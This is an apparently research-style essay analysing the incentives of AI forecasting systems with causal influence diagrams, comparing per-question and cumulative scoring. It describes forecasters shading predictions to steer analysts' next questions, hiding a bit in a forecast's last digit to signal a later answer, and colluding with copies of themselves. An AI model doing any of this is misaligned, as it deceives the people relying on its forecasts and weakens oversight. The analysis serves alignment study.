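No strictly proper scoring rule removes the distortion in every case. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, which allows the probabilities that follow a report to be any function of it. Every such rule fails even in some cases with only one self-consistent report. They also proved that, if the function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the edge of the range.

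For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the slope of the function from report to probability times the report's distance from ½. In the share-price example, the slope is 0.4 and the distance is 0.5, so the limit is 0.2, and the actual gap is also 0.2. The limit is therefore smaller for a system with less influence over the outcome, and the distortion tends to be largest when the system claims near-certainty.

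For yes-or-no events, if the slope has a known limit, the designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like. But such rules penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than the same errors at others, so a system trained with one might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models with linear reactions, so the figure shows that large errors are easy to produce, but not how common they would be in a real market. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that deters it in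 a model with audits.

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each possible response. In the Covid example, "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that the graph alone guarantees that a correct forecast exists exactly when the response d-separates the forecast from the outcome.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one may score better. Suppose a manager will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. The forecaster's score is minus the squared error on the funded project. If the forecaster is honest, the manager funds the better project and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the manager funds the other one, and the false claim is never tested. The other project's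 outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to about −0.19.

Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility result that covers such cases. It applies to any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome can beat a perfect forecast of a hard one. For such a rule, there is always some pattern of responses that makes an incorrect forecast pay best. They offer two ways around this:

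- Pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the manager. The forecaster then gains by steering the manager to the better project, but somebody has to write down what the manager wants, which Hudson points out is often difficult.
- Estimate the penalty for a wrong probability by itself and score only that. In the share-price example this leaves (p − f)², which is lowest at 2/3. The estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a share price on a given date provides only one.

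Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. An outcome that is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the manager towards it. In equilibrium, the manager makes the best choice and every forecaster is honest about it. The main proof assumes the forecasters all know the true probabilities.

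A system that always gave self-consistent answers could still influence the outcome, because a question may have several such answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this concern about purely predictive AI. In Heitzig's example, investors read a forecast of a startup's chance of success. A report of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each become the actual probability. If the reward is 1 minus squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 both earn 0.91 on average, so the system scores the same whether the company probably fails or probably succeeds. Under Heitzig's formula for how the investors react, the highest-scoring reports are 0 and 1, which both earn 0.95.

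Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule. In simple cases, the set is the interval from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. In the share-price example, the interval is 0.4 to 0.667. But the rule can still favour one future over another. In the startup example, the no-forecast probability is 0.4, and the smallest set the rule allows includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9.

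*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the choice of answer out of the trained system. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data and estimates what would follow if a given answer were released. Training never rewards it for the effects of its released answers, so the supervised-learning diagram applies again. Separate code then chooses among the self-consistent answers using written criteria that people can audit. That choice still has consequences, but training has not rewarded the predictor for making it.

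### One question at a time

The remedies above remove an arrow or change what the score measures, whereas per-question scoring only limits an answer's credit to one reward. The answer can still affect that reward through the path A → W → Y → R, so scoring one question at a time does not by itself remove the incentive to influence that question's own outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that their low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers and earns reward only for the current one, can have reason to influence the outcome it predicts. People read its answers, so a prediction that a certain stock will rise could prompt them to buy it. They recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. In their view, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

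## What a run of questions adds under each scoring

A forecaster that answers one question can gain by influencing that question's outcome. When the analyst asks a second question, the first forecast can also influence which question that is and how it turns out. The path test shows when the forecaster has a reason to use this influence. No published diagram seems to compare the two scorings over a run of questions, so the results here come from applying published tests and are not themselves published.

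### The two-question diagram

The full diagram has fourteen arrows, grouped here by the node they enter. Nothing enters Q₁.

| Node | Arrows from | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ | Q₁ (information link) | The system sees the question before it forecasts |
| W₁ | A₁ | The analyst reads the forecast and may trade on it |
| Y₁ | Q₁, W₁ | The question determines whose price counts, and the market determines the price |
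| R₁ | A₁, Y₁ | The score compares the forecast with the price |
| Q₂ | W₁ | The analyst chooses the next question after reading the forecast |
| A₂ | Q₂ (information link) | The system sees the new question before it forecasts |
| W₂ | W₁, A₂ | The market carries on from where it was, and the analyst reads the new forecast |
| Y₂ | Q₂, W₂ | The new question and the later market determine the second price |
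| R₂ | A₂, Y₂ | The score compares the second forecast with the second price |

No arrow runs from Y₁ to Q₂, so the analyst asks the second question without knowing the first outcome. If the analyst waited for the price, the arrow Y₁ → Q₂ would add another route from the first forecast to the second question. No arrow runs from W₂ back to Y₁ either, so the first price has to settle before the second exchange can affect it. The answerer also has no memory of the first exchange.

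### Comparison with a Markov decision process

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew a diagram of a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual setting for summed reward. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the state and action together determine the next state. The diagram contains the path A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃, where A is an action, S a state and R a reward. Because the agent maximises total reward, it has a reason to use its first action to influence the third state. This is the intended behaviour for a robot that has to cross a room.

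The forecasting diagram has a similar chain of states but a different kind of reward. In the MDP, the reward depends only on the state, so the agent can raise it only by changing the state. A forecaster's score depends on how well its answer matches the outcome, so it can score well without changing the state. It has an incentive to influence later states only because its scores are added up.

The numbering differs too. R₁ in the MDP is the reward for the starting state, which no action can affect, so the earliest reward that A₁ can change is R₂. The MDP agent also sees the whole state. The forecaster sees the question but not the state of the market or of the analyst, so it is closer to the agent in the same paper's partially observed version, which has information links from past observations and rewards because they give information about the hidden state.

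The nearest published counterpart to per-question scoring is the paper's diagram of Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services. Each service has its own decision and reward, and one service's output can be another's input. Per-question scoring similarly treats each of a single forecaster's answers as though it came from a separate service.

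### Reducing two decisions to one

The tests for control and response incentives in *Agent Incentives* cover diagrams with one decision, but this diagram has two. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes two ways to apply single-decision tests in such cases. One is to fix the rules for all decisions except the one being tested. The other is to treat the whole policy as a single decision that sets all the rules.

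We can find what the first answer has a reason to influence by fixing the rule for A₂. A₂ then becomes a chance node that gives a set forecast for each possible question, and its information link becomes an ordinary causal arrow. The natural choice is the A₂ rule from a pair of rules that together earn the highest total. In that pair, the rule for the first answer is also the best reply to the fixed rule, so the single-decision definitions apply to it.

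Everitt and colleagues point out that treating both rules as one decision hides which decision an incentive belongs to. For example, both forecasts can affect W₂, so a control incentive on W₂ might come from either. This approach also cannot represent per-question scoring, since a single decision that maximises R₁ + R₂ is cumulative scoring by definition.

### Applying the control test to the first answer

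With the rule for A₂ fixed, four directed paths lead from the first forecast to the second reward:

- A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂
- A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂
- A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → A₂ → R₂
- A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → A₂ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂

Two more paths run through A₂, because a different question gets a different forecast, which enters the score and may also move the market.

Under cumulative scoring, R₂ is one of the rewards that A₁ is meant to maximise. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on Q₂, A₂, W₂ and Y₂, as well as on W₁ and Y₁.

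Under per-question scoring, R₂ does not count for A₁. The four paths no longer end at a reward for the first answer, so the control incentives on Q₂, A₂, W₂ and Y₂ disappear. The path A₁ → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁ remains, and so does the incentive to influence the first question's own outcome.

Under per-question scoring, the best first forecast can still change the next question as a side effect, but the system has no reason to choose a forecast for that effect. The diagram admits an impact incentive on Q₂ under both scorings because Q₂ and R₁ are both downstream of A₁.

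### An example of the control incentive

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the control incentive by splitting the decision into two copies, one of which acts only through the variable of interest. Here, the first copy of the forecast would go to the scorer and the market, and the second would only determine what the analyst asks next. There is a control incentive on Q₂ if the second copy affects reward.

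Suppose the retailer's shares trade at 50 dollars today and the system's best estimate for next week is 46. If the system forecasts a price below 48 dollars, the analyst investigates by asking about the price after the quarterly results, where the best average score is −25. Otherwise, the analyst asks about the water company, where the best average score is −1. Assume that forecasts do not move either price.

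Raising the first forecast from 46 to 48 loses 4 points under squared error but gains 24 on the next question, so 48 is the best answer under cumulative scoring. If we keep the forecast at 48 but have the analyst ask the question that would have followed a forecast of 46, the total falls by 24, so the system has a control incentive on Q₂.

Now suppose the best estimate is 40. Avoiding the hard question would require a forecast 8 dollars too high, which would lose 64 points, so an honest 40 is best under both scorings. The control incentive remains, because switching the question alone would raise the total by 24. A control incentive on the next question therefore doesn't imply a distorted forecast, because distortion raises the total only if switching the question gains more points than the forecast error loses.

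### A profile that affects only the next question

The scorings also differ on the response test. Suppose the system can see a profile P of the analyst before it gives its first forecast. The profile records whether the analyst follows up on alarming forecasts or always moves on to a routine question. It affects only the choice of the second question, so we add the arrow P → Q₂ and the information link P → A₁.

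Does the system have a reason to use the profile in its first forecast? To find out, we treat the system's other observation, Q₁, and its decision, A₁, as known, and check whether they d-separate P from the rewards that count. Under per-question scoring, only R₁ counts:

- P → A₁ → R₁ is blocked at A₁, a known variable in a chain. The same applies to any path that continues from A₁ to W₁.
- P → A₁ ← Q₁ → Y₁ → R₁ is open at A₁, a known collider, but blocked at Q₁, a known fork.
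- P → Q₂ ← W₁ → Y₁ → R₁ is blocked at Q₂, a collider. When the system gives its first forecast, neither Q₂ nor anything downstream of it is known.

Any other path from P through Q₂ to R₁ also contains an unknown collider. The profile is therefore nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction has no link from P to A₁ and the diagram admits no response incentive on the profile.

Under cumulative scoring, R₂ also counts. The path P → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ is open because it is a chain with no known variable on it. The link from P to A₁ stays in the minimal reduction, and the diagram admits a response incentive on P.

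With the numbers above and a best estimate of 46, the incentive is actually present. If the analyst follows up on alarming forecasts, the best first answer is 48. If the analyst always asks about the water company next, the best answer is 46, because raising the forecast to 48 would lose 4 points and gain nothing. Under cumulative scoring, every optimal policy therefore gives these two analysts different forecasts from the same question and evidence, whereas under per-question scoring both get 46.

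A firm could look for this difference by changing only the profile and comparing the first forecasts. The firm would have to be sure that the profile has no other effects. If the profile also predicted how much the analyst trades, an arrow P → W₁ would open the path P → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁, and the system would have a reason to use the profile even under per-question scoring. If the profile affected which question the analyst asks first, the path P → Q₁ → A₁ would be enough for a response incentive, just as race affects a predicted grade through the applicant's school. The comparison would therefore have to hold the first question fixed. Even then, a difference would not prove cumulative scoring, because an optimal policy may respond to an irrelevant variable when several answers are equally good.

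The profile can legitimately matter to the *second* forecast under either scoring. Q₂ is a collider, so once the system knows it, the path P → Q₂ ← W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ is open. If an analyst who rarely follows up asks about the quarterly results, something unusual has probably happened in the market. The same question is weaker evidence of that when it comes from an analyst who often follows up.

The tests give the following results for the first forecast, with the rule for the second forecast fixed.

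| Variable | Per-question scoring admits | Cumulative scoring admits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q₁, the first question | Response incentive | Response incentive |
| P, the analyst's profile | Neither | Response incentive |
| W₁, market and analyst after the first forecast | Control incentive | Control incentive |
| Y₁, the first price | Control incentive | Control incentive |
| Q₂, the second question | Neither | Control incentive |
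| A₂, the second forecast | Neither | Control incentive |
| W₂, market and analyst after the second forecast | Neither | Control incentive |
| Y₂, the second price | Neither | Control incentive |

### Longer runs and discounting

A third question repeats the pattern, with arrows from W₂ to Q₃ and W₃. Under cumulative scoring, the first answer then has a path to R₃ through each later question and outcome. In a run of n questions, the diagram admits a control incentive for the first answer on every later question, state and outcome. Under per-question scoring, it admits a control incentive for any answer only on that answer's own W and Y, however long the run.

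Each state of the market can affect the next either directly or through the next question and its forecast, so 2ʲ directed paths connect the first forecast to the jth reward. That makes 4 paths to the second reward, 8 to the third and 1,024 to the tenth. If the firm fixed its questions in advance, only one path to each later reward would remain, through the market. The number of paths doesn't measure the strength of the incentive, because many weak effects may matter less than one strong one.

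The last answer in a run has the same objective under both scorings, since there are no later rewards to add. The second-to-last answer can influence one later score, and earlier answers can influence more. If the system can tell how far through the run it is, its best policy may be to distort early forecasts and report the last ones honestly, except where a forecast can influence its own outcome.

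Discounting lies between per-question scoring (γ = 0) and cumulative scoring (γ = 1). For any discount factor γ, answer i maximises the expected value of

Rᵢ + γRᵢ₊₁ + γ²Rᵢ₊₂ + …

The graph tests give the same results for γ = 0.01 as for γ = 1, because any positive γ keeps every later reward in the objective, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't remove an arrow.

Discounting can still change the best answer. In the example with a best estimate of 46, shading the forecast loses 4 points and gains 24γ, so it raises the total only if γ is above 1/6. At γ = 0.1, the system reports 46 to both analysts and no longer has a response incentive on the profile. The control incentive on the next question remains, because changing the question would still change the discounted total by 2.4 points. Discounting can therefore weaken an incentive until it no longer affects the answer, but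 the graph rules the incentive out only if γ is exactly 0.

### What is proved for several decisions

The most complete results for several decisions concern value of information, or whether an agent could do better by observing a variable. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents the first test proved to be complete. The test deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time until only requisite ones remain. Deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, but the order of deletion does not affect the final graph. Observing a chance node is valuable in at least one model with the original graph if the link from that node to the decision remains, and in none if the link is deleted. The open-source library PyCID can run the test.

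The theorem holds only for soluble diagrams, in which the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules its earlier decisions followed. To check this, we add a node Π for each decision's rule, with an arrow into that decision. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that each decision and its observations d-separate the rules for all earlier decisions from the rewards downstream of that decision.

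The two-question diagram fails this check under cumulative scoring. The path Π₁ → A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ contains neither Q₂ nor A₂, so the rule for the first forecast is relevant to the second. The best second forecast depends on the state of the market, which depends on a first forecast that the system can't remember. The opposite order also fails, because Π₂ → A₂ → R₂ is open when only Q₁ and A₁ are known. Giving the system a memory of the first question and forecast fixes this, because A₁ is then known when the system makes its second forecast, which blocks the path from Π₁.

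A single-decision proof does not carry over directly, because a later decision can do an earlier decision's job. Suppose two decisions in a row can both see a random bit, and the reward depends on whether the later one matches it. The earlier decision doesn't need to see the bit at all. To construct a model in which it does, van Merwijk and colleagues give the later decision a task of its own:

1. The earlier decision selects a position in a hidden string of random bits.
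2. The later decision sees that position and the bit there, and nothing else about the string.
3. The later decision earns 1 for naming a position and its correct bit. It can be sure of this only by naming the position it was shown.
4. That answer reveals what the earlier decision selected, so the model can pay another 1 if the selection matched the original random bit.

The agent must now observe the original bit when making the earlier decision to guarantee the full reward of 2. The general proof arranges many such tasks in a tree and solves them from the last decision back to the first.

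#### Remembering an earlier answer

The 2022 theorem does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. An agent often gains nothing from remembering, because it can choose the best first decision in advance and later assume it was taken. But Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give a simple case where remembering helps. The agent sees a coin when making its first decision, but sees only that decision when making its second. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If the agent copies the coin in its first decision and copies that decision in its second, its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.

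The same thing could happen in a run of questions. Suppose the system sees the analyst's profile, P, only before the first forecast, and later remembers the forecast but not the profile. Let P and W₁ be independent coin flips, let Q₂ show only whether they match, and let the second outcome copy W₁. Q₂ alone gives no information about W₁. But if the first forecast encodes the profile, the system can combine it with Q₂ to work out W₁ and predict the second outcome perfectly.

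This model is artificial, but sending the message could lower the score very little. Changing a price forecast by one cent loses 0.0001 points under squared error, and the last digit could carry one bit. Under cumulative scoring, the system has a reason to send the message if it raises later scores by more than that loss, whereas per-question scoring gives the first answer no credit for later improvements.

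Diagrams like this one are insoluble. A 2020 criterion by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim can rule out value of information in insoluble diagrams and identify past decisions that are safe to forget. It is not known whether the criterion finds every case that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but whether the others are necessary is still an open question.

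#### Control incentives with both answers free

The theory of control and response incentives is less developed for several decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues left both kinds of incentive to future work, and the longer 2025 version of the paper by Carey and colleagues outlines how the definitions might be generalised. The main results for the two-question diagram do not require a general theorem.

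Under per-question scoring, the second answer has no path to R₁, so the rule for choosing it doesn't affect which first answer is best. The first answer also can't affect R₁ through Q₂. The conclusion that there is no control incentive on the next question therefore holds whatever rule the system uses to choose A₂.

For cumulative scoring, we can adapt the copying construction from *Agent Incentives*. Let A₁ be 0 or 1, let W₁, Q₂, Y₂ and R₂ each copy the variable before it, and let R₁ be 0. The best first answer is then 1, because it makes Q₂, and therefore R₂, equal to 1 whatever the second answer is. Replacing Q₂ with W₂ in the chain shows that the first answer can also earn reward by influencing how the next question turns out. We can build both models because neither path to R₂ goes through A₂.

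Carey and colleagues state a related condition for intentional manipulation. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to get an outcome only if there is a path from its decision through the variable to the outcome. If the path goes through any of the agent's later decisions, the observation that leads into each of them must be valuable. Paths that avoid A₂ meet this second requirement automatically. Paths through A₂ meet it only if the second question is worth observing, and a forecaster can hardly answer a question without seeing it.

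#### When the second answer adapts

Holding the second rule fixed can still misrepresent what the system gains from its first answer. Suppose the second question is already settled, and a high first forecast reliably raises the second price by 3 dollars. A system that remembers its first forecast adds 3 dollars to its second one and scores as well as before. The first forecast therefore does not affect the second score, so the system has no reason to change it.

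By the definition, there is nevertheless a control incentive on W₂. The definition's test changes the market as though the first forecast had been high, but the second forecast still responds to the first forecast the system actually gave. The second forecast is then off by 3 dollars and loses 9 points. In practice, the effects through the market and through memory cancel. If a system can adjust its later forecasts, its first answer matters mainly because it can make later outcomes easier or harder to predict, not because it can move them up or down.

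Everitt and colleagues object more generally to fixed rules. Control incentives and value of information are defined by hypothetical changes to the environment, and other decision-makers may behave differently after such a change. The single-decision tests are appropriate when nothing else adapts to the change. Analysts might adapt, for instance by starting to distrust the system's calmer forecasts if they learned that it could see their profiles. The diagram would then need to represent them as agents too.

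Their other example is actor-critic, a common training method in which one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor is rewarded only for a good score from the critic, so by the single-decision test it has no control incentive on the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict actual reward, so the actor behaves as though it had that incentive. The same could happen to a forecaster under per-question scoring if the firm scored answers with a learned evaluator, trained to predict the total score for the month, instead of comparing them with actual prices. Each answer would earn only one score, but that score would include the answer's expected effect on later questions.

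## Assumptions that can overturn the diagram's verdict

In the two-question diagram, no path leads from the second question back to the first reward, so per-question scoring gives the first answer no control incentive on what the analyst asks next. A learned evaluator that anticipates later scores would undo this result, but so can more ordinary conditions, such as a long wait for the outcome.

### Outcomes that settle late

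The diagram assumes that the first price settles before anyone reads the second answer. The running example may not meet this condition, because the first price is a week away and the analyst could ask the next question the same afternoon. The second forecast could then move the market before the first price settles. In the stock-price example that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019, the scorer also learns the price only a week after the answer.

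If the second answer can affect the first price, the diagram needs the extra arrow W₂ → Y₁. This completes the path

A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → A₂ → W₂ → Y₁ → R₁

R₁ is the first answer's own reward, so the diagram now admits a control incentive on the second question even under per-question scoring.

In an example with invented numbers, the analyst asks in October what the retailer's share price will be at the end of the year, and the system's best estimate is 46 dollars. If the forecast is below 48, the analyst worries about the retailer's debts and asks what its bonds will be worth at the end of November. Investors trade on that second forecast, and the year-end share price then has a standard deviation of 5 dollars. If the first forecast is 48 or more, the analyst asks about a rival's shares instead, and the standard deviation is 2 dollars. The average year-end price is 46 dollars in both cases.

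The average first score is minus the variance of the price, minus the squared distance between the forecast and 46:

- a forecast of 46 earns −25 − 0 = −25
- a forecast of 48 earns −4 − 4 = −8

The best forecast is therefore 48, although only the first score counts. If the forecast stayed at 48 but the analyst asked about the bonds anyway, the score would fall to −29, so the system has a control incentive on the second question. This holds even if the second answer is honest and scored only for its own accuracy, because the price moves as soon as investors read that answer.

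Per-question scoring can cause steering that cumulative scoring would prevent. Suppose the best average score is −1 on the bond question and −40 on the question about the rival. Steering the analyst towards the rival gains 17 points on the first question and loses 39 on the second. If both forecasters answer the second question honestly, the cumulative forecaster reports 46 on the first question and the per-question forecaster reports 48.

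The best reply is that the theorem still holds and the diagram was wrong. The firm can find this kind of error by checking its calendar to see whether people will read any later answer before an earlier outcome settles. Such an overlap matters only if the later answer can affect the earlier outcome. A forecast of December's rainfall can remain unresolved while any number of other questions are answered without causing this problem, because no answer changes the rain.

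### Missing arrows and changing graphs

The method needs a correct diagram, as Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 and again in *Agent Incentives*. Designers choose much of the diagram's structure, but not an analyst's state of mind. This result, though, doesn't require the firm to know much about that state of mind.

Under per-question scoring, an incentive to influence Q₂ requires a path from Q₂ to R₁. Such a path can lead from the second exchange back to the first only through an arrow into Y₁ or R₁, because an arrow into W₁ would create a cycle and the first answer comes too early to use anything from the second exchange. The result therefore holds even if the firm is wrong about how the analyst picks questions.

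This also covers some routes that nobody thought of. The 2019 paper gives an example of actions with unexpected effects, citing a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. If a forecaster found a similar trick that let it write the analyst's next question, the trick would not affect its first score, as long as no path led from that question back to the score.

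An arrow into Y₁ represents the timing problem. An arrow into R₁ would come from the firm's own scoring code, where designers can still make mistakes. Suppose the training code subtracts the week's average score from every score, so that a week of hard questions doesn't look like poor work. If the week has two questions, the first reward becomes (first score − second score) / 2, so a lower second score raises the first reward.

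In the earlier example, a forecast below 48 dollars leads to a question with a best average score of −25, and a higher forecast leads to one with a best average score of −1. If the best estimate is 49, a forecast of 47.99 loses about 1 point on the first question and lowers the second score by 24. The first reward rises by half the difference, or about 11.5. Although the firm chose per-question scoring, one line of its code gave the forecaster a reason to seek out hard questions.

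When the graph's structure is uncertain, the 2019 paper suggests repeating the analysis for several possible graphs. For this result, the firm only needs to check whether a doubtful arrow could help complete a path from the second question to the first reward.

A graph whose structure changes is harder to handle. The second answer may affect the retailer's price if the analyst asks about the retailer again, but not if the question is about a water company. Everitt and colleagues recommended decision trees for such cases, because a tree can have a different structure on each branch. However, trees can become large. With 100 possible first forecasts and ten follow-up questions, a tree has 1,000 branches before the second forecast.

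A simpler method is to draw every arrow that could exist on any branch in one graph. If the combined graph has no path from Q₂ to R₁, no branch has one. This method gives more false alarms, and it fails if the arrows form a cycle. For example, the analyst might sometimes wait for the first price before asking the second question, and sometimes ask early enough for the second answer to affect that price. The modeller would then need separate nodes for different dates.

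A correct picture of the environment can still be the wrong diagram for the training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions a supervisor can override. They compared training objectives that all lead to the same policies when nobody intervenes:

- Searching directly for the policy with the highest total reward takes the overrides into account, so the diagram admits incentives to avoid them.
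- Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow, converges to the policy that would be best without any overrides.
- One version of a related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the actions that were really carried out. Its objective sometimes has no solution, and no single-decision diagram can represent it in full.

The firm therefore has to know both which rewards it gives and how its algorithm uses them. What the system has learned about its environment also matters. A forecaster that wrongly assumed its second answers could move the first price might steer the analyst even though no such causal path existed.

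### Answers as evidence about other answers

Everitt and colleagues also acknowledged in 2019 that the diagrams effectively assume causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action only by what it causes. An agent might instead treat its own answer as evidence about how it answers elsewhere. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compared three ways to calculate the expected reward U of a decision D. Write o for what the agent has observed and Π for the rule behind its decision:

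- causal: E[ U | do(D = d), o ]
- evidential: E[ U | D = d, o ]
- functional: E[ U | do(Π = π) ]

The word "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable and cuts the arrows into it. Without "do", the formula treats the decision as evidence about other variables. The functional formula selects a rule rather than a single action, and it does not condition on what the agent has observed.

MacDermott and colleagues apply these formulas to a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. A path connects their decisions through the shared code:

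decision ← rule ← shared code → twin's rule → twin's decision

A causal reasoner treats its decision as set from outside, which cuts the first link. It therefore learns nothing about its twin from its decision, and it defects. An evidential reasoner leaves the link in place and cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that its twin cooperates. A functional reasoner also cooperates, because it treats the twin's rule as a logical consequence of its own.

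The same could happen with a forecaster, since one trained network gives all the answers. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay about agents that maximise only their immediate reward, describes a button that pays 1 point now and takes 10 points away in the next episode. An agent scored on one episode at a time may still refrain from pressing it, if it reasons that its predecessors think as it does and so made the same choice. Pressing would then give it a score of −9 (1 point for its own press, minus 10 for its predecessor's), and refraining would give it 0.

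#### Successive answers as a prisoner's dilemma

The forecasting example can take the same form, again with invented numbers. Suppose that each answer earns only its own score, and that in every exchange the best estimate is 2 dollars below the figure that would keep the analyst calm. An honest forecast makes the next question hard, with a variance of 25. Raising the forecast by 2 dollars loses 4 points but makes the next question easy, with a variance of 1.

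| This answer | Previous answer honest | Previous answer raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | −25 | −1 |
| Raised | −29 | −5 |

An honest forecast scores 4 points better in both columns, so a causal reasoner forecasts honestly and scores −25 every time. A functional reasoner compares whole rules, and the rule of always raising the forecast scores −5. The functional reasoner therefore steers the analyst under per-question scoring, even though no causal path rewards it for doing so.

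An evidential reasoner behaves differently here because it sees the question first. A hard question shows that the previous answer was honest, and an easy one shows that it was raised, so the forecaster already knows which column it is in and does best by answering honestly. MacDermott and colleagues find the same difference in a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the player not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the player can see the contents, an evidential reasoner takes both boxes, while a functional reasoner still leaves the thousand.

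This protection depends on the question revealing everything relevant about earlier answers. If calm forecasts also steadied the market in a way the system couldn't observe, raising the current forecast would be evidence of a steadier market, and an evidential reasoner might raise it for that reason.

#### Uncertainty about who gets the reward

Even a causal reasoner can appear to cooperate if it is unsure whose reward it will get. In another example in the essay, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before scoring. On average, cooperating earns 1 instead of 0.5 if the other agent cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if it defects, so both agents cooperate.

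A firm could create a similar incentive through careless record-keeping. Suppose that, with probability q, the first answer receives the second score instead of its own. Raising the forecast from 46 to 48 then loses an expected 4(1 − q) points and gains an expected 24q, so it increases the expected score if q is above 1/7. An AI's uncertainty about which question it is answering wouldn't create this incentive by itself, because an answer can affect only later questions.

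#### Would a trained forecaster reason this way?

One answer in the essay is to build agents with a deliberately limited decision theory, so that they always defect against copies of themselves and never accept deals of this kind. Causal decision theory meets several of the essay's requirements. But a causal reasoner does worse in many of these problems, so according to the essay it will probably modify itself into something else if it can.

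A reader's comment below the essay makes the more practical point that policy-gradient training, which makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that follows, favours defection in such dilemmas. In the table, honesty scores better in both columns, so this training would favour it. The comment adds that selection between whole policies could favour collusion instead. If the firm trained several forecasters, each with its own analysts, and kept the one with the best average score, it would in effect return to cumulative scoring and prefer a forecaster that scores −5 to one that scores −25.

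### Steering without intending to

Ruling out a control incentive doesn't rule out steering, because a system can also influence the next question as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for it if that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car is a side effect, because knowing that it would happen anyway wouldn't change his decision.

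Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for intention is the same as the one for a control incentive, but the two can differ in a given case. Take the forecaster under cumulative scoring, where a forecast of 48 leads to an easy question and a lower one to a hard question:

- With a best estimate of 46, it reports 48. If a forecast of 46 were certain to bring the easy question too, 46 would be 4 points better, so the system intends to get the easy question.
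- With a best estimate of 40, it reports 40 and gets the hard question. If a forecast of 48 were certain to bring the hard question too, it would still be 64 points worse. The system has a control incentive on the question but doesn't intend to get the hard one.

Under per-question scoring, with outcomes that settle in time, the forecaster doesn't intend either question, but it may still steer the analyst in the same direction. Suppose the best estimate is 46, and a forecast of 48 would steady the retailer's shares enough to cut the standard deviation of this week's price from 3 dollars to 1. The forecaster loses 4 points for the error and gains 8 from the lower variance, so it reports 48. The analyst then moves on to the water company. The forecaster has an impact incentive on the next question without a control incentive.

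A forecaster with no incentive to choose the next question also has no incentive to leave the choice to the analyst. If the calmer forecast diverts attention from real trouble at the retailer, the score doesn't reflect that harm. When two answers earn the same score, the forecaster has no incentive to prefer either. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets full reward if a user watches. The user will watch either something that suits their tastes or something addictive, so both policies are optimal and the reward gives the system no reason to prefer the harmless one.

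#### Testing for intention

The firm could tell the two kinds of steering apart with the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose, which fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The analyst would ask about the water company regardless of the forecast, and the system would have a chance to adapt. The cumulative forecaster with a best estimate of 46 would then go back to reporting 46, while the forecaster that was steadying the shares would keep reporting 48.

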